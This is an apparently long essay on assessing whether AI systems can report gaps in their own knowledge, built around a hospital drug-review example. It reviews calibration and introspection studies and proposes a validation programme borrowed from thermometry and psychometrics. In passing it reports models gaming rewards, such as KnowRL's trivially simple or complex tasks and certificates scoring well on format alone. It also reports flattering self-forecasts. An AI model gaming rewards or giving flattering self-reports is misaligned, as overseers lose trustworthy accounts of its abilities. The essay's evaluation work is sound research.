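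On very hard questions, a model can score well by always claiming not to know the answer. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of graduate-level science questions for its "knowledge boundary" score. The score is the share of questions that a model either gets right and claims to know or gets wrong and claims not to know. A model that failed 85% of the questions and always claimed not to know would score 85%.

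Caution can also improve results without any gain in self-knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and each model could do about half the jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. Declining at random would earn nothing on average, so Sonnet must have had some ability to pick out the feasible jobs from the start.

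A high d′ shows that a model isn't just answering yes to every question or no to every question, but the model could still get that score by judging how obscure each question looks. The score might then be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Learning from a track record

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. Ten small open models had to estimate their chance of being right before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a probe on each model's hidden representations reached a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of training. Some of that gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number.

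Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with accuracy, which is the probability that the model gives to the right option, and with consistency, which measures how heavily the model favours a single option, right or wrong. A model that reliably picks the same wrong answer has high consistency but low accuracy.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident about many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test questions came from different specialities than the training ones. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine, their confidence tracked consistency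 there too.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its own track record on questions close to its training data, much as an outside observer could, and that on questions further away it relies on how settled its own answer is. So the best scores came from the knowledge that least resembles introspection. This may also explain why the models in Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) could learn to predict which questions they could answer but were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

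A hospital's system that always gives the same wrong answer about the antifungal would therefore probably be confident in that answer, even after such training. Yax and colleagues think errors like this may be undetectable from the inside. Their models answered without reasoning step by step, and larger models that do reason might behave differently.

### Looking for self-knowledge inside the model

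Research on introspection offers better evidence that some self-reports depend on a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that activity to a model while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In his example, Opus 4.1 mentioned the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it, and reported nothing unusual when he injected nothing.

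The matched control makes this convincing because the report changed when the internal state did. However, Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and it concerns something present in the model, whereas a model that has never read about the liver injuries has no "liver injury" activity to notice.

Lindsey cites work by other researchers that relates more closely to ignorance. It identified circuits involved in telling known entities from unknown ones. Such a circuit could help a model decline a question about an invented drug. But recognising a drug's name is different from knowing a particular fact about the drug. The hospital's system would recognise both the blood-pressure drug and the antifungal, yet have no information about their combined effect on the liver.

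Some self-knowledge is about habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure" without being trained to describe itself. A drug-review system might similarly learn to report that it tends to ignore archives, which would be very useful, but the experiment doesn't show that a model can list the facts it lacks.

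### Certificates of ignorance

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-14B to fill in a certificate, similar to a small gap report, when given a question that combines two fields, such as biology and economics. In the certificate, the model describes the missing combination of knowledge, lists the concepts required, suggests a search query and states how confident it is of its ignorance. Qwen3-14B had itself written the 7,347 questions by merging pairs of existing ones.

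Half of the reward depends on how many words the search query shares with a prepared list of concepts. Another 30% depends on the number of concepts listed, up to three, and the last 20% requires the certificate to be valid JSON, a standard data format. A correctly formatted certificate with any three concepts would therefore earn half the maximum reward even if its search query were useless. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model could have answered the question or on the stated confidence of ignorance.

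On 735 new questions, 99.46% of the certificates were valid JSON, and they averaged 0.967 on a "specificity" score that only counts concepts, up to four. The content improved much less. In a comparison on 100 questions, training raised the overlap with the prepared concepts from 0.0421 to 0.0436. Because Sahoo classed every test question as an unknown unknown, the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that issued a certificate for every question, even those it could easily answer, would have scored just as well.

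Sahoo also built a probe that measures how much a model's answers vary when the question is reworded. It sorted questions into known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But the labels were based on each question's source. Ordinary exam questions counted as known knowns, harder versions as known unknowns, and merged questions as unknown unknowns. Even a perfect probe would therefore have identified the type of question, not whether the model could answer it.

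So the reward and the probe mostly measure format and question type. The search query is the most promising part, because someone could run the search and check whether the results let the model answer. Sahoo lists a trial in a working search system as future work.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) has a similar weakness. It had a model invent tasks and judge eight times whether it could do each one, then rewarded the model when its answers matched. A model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward. Kale and Dhami noticed models gaming the reward with very simple or very complex tasks, and added filters to stop it.

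An outside check used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 62.2 to 68.3. If the score is for spotting unanswerable questions, a model that called all 1,000 unanswerable would have scored 66.7.

### Forecasters that ask what they might be missing

Format also makes it harder to interpret a study that seems to connect awareness of ignorance with accuracy. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes BTF-2, a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events from late 2025 using web pages saved beforehand. On 1,367 questions, the best agent had an average Brier penalty of 0.119. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.130, 0.141 and 0.152. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which built the best agent.

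Gemini 3.1 Pro then read every agent's rationale and ranked ten features of good forecasting by how prominent each was in it. Three of the features concern what a forecaster might be missing: reasons the forecast could fail, other ways of reading the evidence, and unlikely events outside any trend. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, adds up how often each of these three ranked in the top three. The total is 61% for the best agent, 15% for Opus, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini.

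A rationale with two of these features counts twice in that sum, so the share of the best agent's rationales with at least one of them is between 38% and 61%. That is still far above Opus's share, which is at most 15%.

Some of the difference comes from how the agents write. FutureSearch designed its agent's rationales to include a section headed "Strongest Arguments for No", and the other agents had no such template. The ranking also has only three places for each rationale. Accounts of searching for information took one of them in 84–97% of the other agents' rationales but only 38% of the best agent's, which left more room for other features. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings partly reflect conventions about what to emphasize.

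Schwarz says nobody knows whether this reasoning causes the better forecasts. Liptay and colleagues list other techniques that improve accuracy, such as averaging several runs and correcting for past miscalibration. Simply averaging four ordinary agents gave a penalty of 0.125, almost halfway from Opus's penalty to the best agent's.

A controlled trial would add a request for such reasoning to one agent's instructions and change nothing else. The closest results are mixed. A prompt with forecasting tips didn't change the Opus agent's score of 0.131 on the full set of 1,417 questions, but it improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129 when Gemini worked from research supplied in advance. FutureSearch keeps its production system's internals private, so outsiders can't remove the section on opposing arguments and see whether accuracy falls. They could run the trial on a public model, perhaps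 with the 1,907 questions that Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page lists for the benchmark's successor.

### Supplying what is missing

A tester can run a controlled experiment on a gap report without a full answer key. Suppose the system reports that it lacked the 2019 trial, could not search the interaction database and found no trial that enrolled pregnant women. The tester adds the 2019 trial to the file, changes nothing else and runs the system again.

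| Change in the gap report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the entry about the 2019 trial disappears | The entry depended on the missing document |
| Nothing disappears | The entry is a standard caveat, or the system ignored the new document |
| All three entries disappear | The extra document made the system less cautious in general |
| The 2019 entry disappears and a new one appears | The trial may have raised a new question |

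The tester can check the log to see whether the system opened the document. Because gap reports vary from run to run, the tester should repeat both versions several times. A third version, with an irrelevant document of the same length, also helps the tester check whether the entry disappears just because the file is longer.

Lindsey sets a similar condition for introspection, which he calls grounding. If the internal state were different, the model's description of it would change. The supply test changes the file rather than the internal state, so a system can pass by comparing the file with the request, and the hospital has no reason to object if it does this without introspection.

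Some models already fail a version of this test. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented future events, Llama-3.1-8B usually abstained even when it had the relevant facts. Park and colleagues taught models fictional facts, then trained them on ordinary trivia to judge what they knew. The models also got better at judging whether they knew the fictional facts, even though they had been trained to make this judgment only about trivia. A stricter test would be to ask the same model about a fact before and after teaching it that fact.

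The tester can work from the gaps that the system itself lists, so the test also covers gaps that nobody planted. If the system lists a lack of trials in pregnant women, the tester could write a fictional trial that enrolled them and see whether the system removes that entry. But this checks only the gaps that the system listed. To look for omissions, the tester can supply documents that the system did not request, such as letters from the regulator's archive. If a letter changes the system's conclusion about safety, the original report left out a gap that mattered.

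### Could another model have written it?

A gap report can pass the supply test even if a competent outsider could have guessed everything in it. To check for this, a tester asks another model to predict what the system will miss. If the prediction is as good as the system's own report, the report may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

One example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a finding that a model could identify its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. But when asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. Anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compares a model's report with the guess of another model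 that sees the same prompt and sentence.

Models mostly do no better than outsiders at predicting which questions they will get right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it could answer an exam question, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered 78.3% of such questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about as well, which weakens the comparison. They found the same pattern in other settings, and also found that a model trained on the records of eight models predicted each one better than a model trained on that model's record alone.

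Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide some self-knowledge. Models are right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model can predict another's success fairly well. On the questions where the models differed, the researchers found that probes on a model's own representations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This is a small but real sign that models have private information about what they can recall. Because the evidence comes from probes, it doesn't show that a model can put that information into words.

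Studies disagree about whether models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when a model saw the exact test items, its forecasts correlated at only 0.24 with its behaviour. Its behaviour correlated more strongly with its answers about AI agents in general (0.28) and with other models' forecasts about themselves (0.35). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when two small models were each trained to predict their own behaviour, neither predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations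 by other models, including stronger models.

To apply this to gap reports, a tester should follow Ashuach and colleagues in choosing cases where the systems differ. Suppose one system can search the interaction database and another can't. A third model, given only the hospital's request, would have to predict the same gaps for both. If each system's report correctly states whether it searched the database, the report contains information the third model didn't have. But the third model could have written both reports if they warn that "interactions may not have been fully examined".

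## How can a research programme assess a capability it cannot verify?

A tester who plants gaps, convenes a panel and commissions an audit gets three scores for the same system and no true value to compare them with. Physicists and psychologists who faced this problem checked imperfect measures against one another, dropped the inconsistent ones and used the rest to build better ones. A research programme on gap reports can copy much of this method, but it may not produce a measure as trustworthy as a thermometer.

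### Thermometers before temperature

Early thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had calibrated them, but not in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C. To find out which was right, someone had to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but measuring that expansion required a thermometer they could already trust. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, describes two attempts to solve this circular problem.

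In work published in 1772, De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, ice melted at 0 and water boiled at 80. In a mixture that should have been at 40, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. He chose mercury because its reading was the closest. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and John Dalton objected that nobody had settled this.

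Regnault, who published his results in 1847, needed much less theory. He asked only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a body can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when an air thermometer read 350°C, they read 360.5°C with one kind of glass and 354°C with another. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault was a little lucky to get a clear result, because two types of thermometer could each have passed his test and still disagreed.

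Much of this applies to gap reports. According to NYU's notes on an earlier chapter, thermometer makers had to make sure that their fixed points were fixed. Similarly, a tester has to make sure that the system lacks a planted fact. Regnault's test also applies, so two panels with similar members should give a system about the same score. If they don't, there is little point in asking what the score measures.

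The comparison breaks down because a system may have no single level of skill at recognising gaps. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong. If a system does well on missing trials and badly on drug combinations, both scores may be right. (Rankings of uncertainty methods for image classifiers changed with the task in just this way.)

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. There is no reason to expect mercury and air thermometers to share an error, but a panel, an auditor and the system may all have learned from the same published trials. A similar problem arose when the potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay pieces to measure heat beyond the range of ordinary thermometers. His critics preferred other standards, which Chang considers as poorly established as Wedgwood's. "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other," he writes, as quoted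 in NYU's notes. Physicists could return to the furnace with a better instrument, but nobody can recheck for the valve damage until someone suspects it.

### Building a case from predictions

Psychological tests are harder to check than thermometers, because there is no equivalent of a water bath for a quality such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed tests of qualities that no available standard fully defines. They proposed writing down how the quality should relate to other things, deriving predictions from these relations, and checking the predictions. They called the set of relations a nomological network.

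In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with career aims or social class, ambition is an unlikely explanation.

A network for gap reports could include three predictions. A system's recognition score should rise when the system gets a register of all known trials to compare with its file. The score should stay about the same when someone merely tells the system to be careful. It should also predict which systems list gaps that other people discover later.

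Cronbach and Meehl also discuss how a score can mislead. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their work in school, the test is a poor measure of what it is meant to measure. The same would be true if training a system on planted gaps raised its score but didn't help it find more gaps in ordinary reviews. They also cite research on "empathy" tests, in which a judge briefly observed someone and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. The scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so they weren't evidence of insight into anyone in particular. Similarly, a system that adds the same caveats to every review could score well without identifying what any particular review missed.

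They were wary of simply calling a test "valid" and preferred to estimate how much of a score comes from the quality it is meant to measure. If recognising gaps is supposed to be unrelated to caution but the two scores correlate at 0.40, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the recognition score comes from something other than recognising gaps.

Psychologists cite this advice far more often than they follow it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have quantified construct validity this way, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

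### Two traits and three methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) presents a table for separating the effect of a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it. Every score reflects both, so two scores may agree only because they come from the same kind of test. To separate the effects, a tester needs at least two traits and two methods.

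For gap reports, the traits could be recognising gaps and general caution, and the methods could be planted gaps, a panel and an audit. A tester might apply all three methods to 50 systems. The recognition score is the share of real gaps that a system's report lists. Depending on the method, the real gaps are the removed documents, the experts' list or the auditor's list. For planted gaps, the tester subtracts the flags the system raises on matched complete files. The caution score is the number of warnings a system gives on separate requests where the method finds nothing important missing. Each report can have at most 20 entries, so that a system can't match more gaps just by writing more.

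The correlations in this table are invented, and would support a distinct capability:

| Recognition score from | Recognition, planted | Recognition, panel | Recognition, audit | Caution, planted | Caution, panel | Caution, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gaps | – | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Panel | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Audit | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

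The three recognition scores agree with one another (0.56 to 0.60) much more closely than any of them agrees with a caution score, even one from the same method (0.21 to 0.32). A system that does well on planted gaps also tends to do well with the panel and the auditor, and general caution doesn't explain this.

These invented results would not support one:

| Recognition score from | Recognition, planted | Recognition, panel | Recognition, audit | Caution, planted | Caution, panel | Caution, audit |
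|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gaps | – | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Panel | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Audit | 0.28 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The three correlations between recognition scores from different methods are positive, but caution alone could explain them, because the recognition score from one method correlates just as strongly with the caution score from another. A tester who had measured only recognition would not see this. The highest correlations, from 0.58 to 0.68, are between different traits measured by the same method.

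Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed like this. In a 1936 study, three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. In another study, officers rated their own leadership, and their subordinates rated it too. The two groups' ratings of the same quality agreed better with each other than with the other group's ratings of different qualities in only one of 11 cases, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on self-reports.

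Later researchers replaced these comparisons with statistical models, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that the models often fail to produce a solution and that statisticians disagree about which to use. The simpler rules also need plenty of data. With 50 independent systems, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.39 and 0.75. With 20 systems, the range widens to about 0.21 to 0.82, which would make the two tables hard to tell apart.

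Even the first table wouldn't show gaps that all three methods miss. Leaving out these gaps would raise every recognition score by the same proportion, so the correlations wouldn't change.

### The same check on existing benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, then compared how they ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. The models' general ability may explain this, and Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't separate out its effect.

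Anyone testing gap reports should therefore also measure a third trait, such as accuracy on ordinary drug questions. Otherwise the first table might show only that more capable models do better on every measure.

Sharing a format also predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement. If one AI model graded the planted gaps, the panel's matches and the auditor's matches, the recognition scores might agree because they share a grader. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion because AI judges may share biases with the models they judge.

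One benchmark in the study, BBQ, comes close to testing whether a model notices missing information, though it is meant to measure social bias. It tells a model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right reply is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on the reasoning benchmarks than with results on the other bias benchmarks. Noticing that a question lacks a fact may also depend mostly on ordinary reasoning.

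Desai and colleagues found a clear separation between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones. But a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, would produce the same pattern, and they note that their shared-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship. The result is more discouraging than encouraging for a tester who wants to separate a model's knowledge of its limits from its caution.

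### A programme in three stages

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends specifying the nomological network before designing any benchmark. For the drug-review system, the tester could start with cases where the answers are known, move to cases where they arrive later, and only then consider cases where they may never arrive. Chang calls this approach epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, researchers begin from an imperfect starting point and use the results to correct it.

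| | Known answers | Answers that arrive later | Answers that may never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 350 files with one document missing from each, and 350 complete twins | Gap reports saved before the evidence came in, and 160 gaps that new trials or regulators then revealed | 200 live reviews, each followed by one search in an area the report flags and one in an area it doesn't |
| Prediction fixed in advance | Access to a trial register raises detection from 60% to 70% without more false alarms, and recognition scores agree with one another better than with caution scores | A system that scored high in the first stage listed 45% of these gaps, and one that scored low listed 30% | 20% of searches in flagged areas change the hospital's decision, compared with 10% of the others |
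| Result that ends the programme | On two separate sets of files, recognition scores agree no better with one another than with caution scores | The 95% range for the difference lies wholly below 15 points | The 95% range for the difference lies wholly below 10 points |
| Claim that success permits | The system reports this share of gaps of these planted kinds | Scores on planted gaps help to predict which systems list gaps before people discover them | The gap report shows where a search is more likely to pay off |

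The first stage also tests the panel and the auditor. Each should work through about 100 of the incomplete files without knowing which documents are missing. If the experts overlook half of the missing documents, their judgement of gaps that nobody planted deserves little trust.

The figure of 350 files comes from a standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

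(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

independent planted gaps for each system. "Independent" is easy to get wrong. If the pharmacologist saved effort by removing ten documents from each of 35 files, a system that noticed one missing document would probably notice others in the same file. With a correlation of 0.2 between gaps in the same file, she would need about 980 gaps in 98 files to learn as much. Giving both systems the same files can help. If their results differ on only 20% of the gaps, about 155 are enough.

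The correlation table takes more work than the planted gaps, because people have to produce most of its scores. A panel of three would have to make about 3,000 ratings for fifty reports of 20 entries each. At the pace of the scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues, this would take 475 hours for a single request, though merging duplicate entries would reduce the total.

The second stage is slow because, by the same calculation, telling 30% from 45% takes about 160 later discoveries. A hospital that saw ten a year would wait 16 years, so several hospitals would have to pool their saved reports. They could get an answer sooner by testing models trained on text that predates known discoveries, if they could show that the discoveries hadn't leaked into the training text. The tester should also check whether a printed list of standard caveats would have done as well as the high-scoring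 system.

In the third stage, most of the underlying questions remain unanswered even after a search, so the tester can score only what the searches find. To keep the comparison fair, someone should draw the unflagged areas at random from a standard checklist and not tell the searchers which areas the system flagged. At these rates, about 200 searches of each kind of area are enough. This method would not measure what share of all gaps the system finds, and every search would probably miss the valve damage.

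Stopping rules matter because a failed prediction usually has several possible explanations. Cronbach and Meehl list three: the test doesn't measure the quality, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of it. Freiesleben thinks that researchers who test language models should usually suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable advice for any one failure, but if researchers blame the benchmark every time, no result can ever show that their programme has failed.

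The tester might allow one repair per stage, written down before the new data arrive and tested on fresh files, as Cronbach and Meehl require of any revised theory. A second failure would end the attempt to measure a general capability, but the planted tests could continue as a check on whether systems notice missing documents. A result whose range includes both zero and the predicted difference would be inconclusive, and the tester would need more data.

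### What may the tester claim?

People who agreed on every result could still disagree about what to call it.

One position is that converging evidence justifies inferring the capability itself. Cronbach and Meehl argue for this on practical grounds. A counsellor has to forecast how people will behave in situations that no study has covered, and so needs a general idea such as anxiety rather than a list of past correlations. The hospital likewise has to forecast how the system will behave when asked about next year's drugs. If the score correctly predicted things as different as the effect of a trial register, the panel's judgement and a set of later discoveries, it would be strange to call the agreement luck.

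The psychologist Denny Borsboom would not accept this, because he holds that a test is valid only if the quality it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben quotes his remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and replies that such a cause would produce correlations if it existed, and that even if it doesn't, the correlations give some justification for using the word. Someone who favours inferring the capability should abandon the inference if the second stage fails, or if the recognition scores no longer agree once the tester allows for ordinary accuracy. Someone who agrees with Borsboom might change their mind if researchers found a mechanism inside the model and showed that disabling it lowered recognition as measured by all three methods, without changing caution or accuracy.

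Others would assess only whether a gap report helps with a specific decision. In 1950 the psychologist Anne Anastasi called any claim that a test measures more than its criterion "pure speculation". On this view, the hospital should give some doctors the drug review with its gap report and others the review alone, then see which group makes better decisions about stocking the drug. Schwartz and colleagues class such questions, including whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, as programme evaluation, and argue that researchers can't answer them by benchmarking a system's immediate output. This trial doesn't need a theory of self-knowledge, and its results count even if the experts were wrong about which gaps mattered.

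The problem with this position is that the hospital wants gap reports partly for decisions it can't yet name. The position would be much less appealing if general recognition scores could predict, about as well as a separate trial for each decision, how much a report helps with decisions chosen after the scoring. If the scores predicted nothing beyond the decisions already tested, the position's supporters would have been right to go no further than those decisions.

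The most cautious approach is to evaluate the whole process of checks around the system, without making any claim about the system's own capability. In the hexamethonium study, how well the investigator understood his own ignorance mattered less than the fact that nobody made him or the review board look in an older index. Systems also change so often that a validated score may describe a version the hospital no longer uses. A tester can plant a gap and see whether the doctor who makes the decision learns of it, no matter who catches it. Cronbach and Meehl would allow an unvalidated test in such a process, since they accept it as a source of suggestions to be confirmed by other evidence.

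How well this works depends on whether the checks catch what the system misses. Suppose a system reports 60% of the important gaps and an auditor finds half of the rest. Together they find 80%, and a better system that reports 70% would raise the total only to 85%. But if the auditor shares the system's blind spots and finds just a tenth of what it misses, the totals are 64% and 73%, so the patient gets nearly all the benefit of the better system. A hospital whose auditors regularly find what its system left out can ignore the question of capability. If they rarely do, or if the hospital can no longer pay for them, its safety depends mostly on the gap report, and it has to find out how good the system is at reporting gaps.
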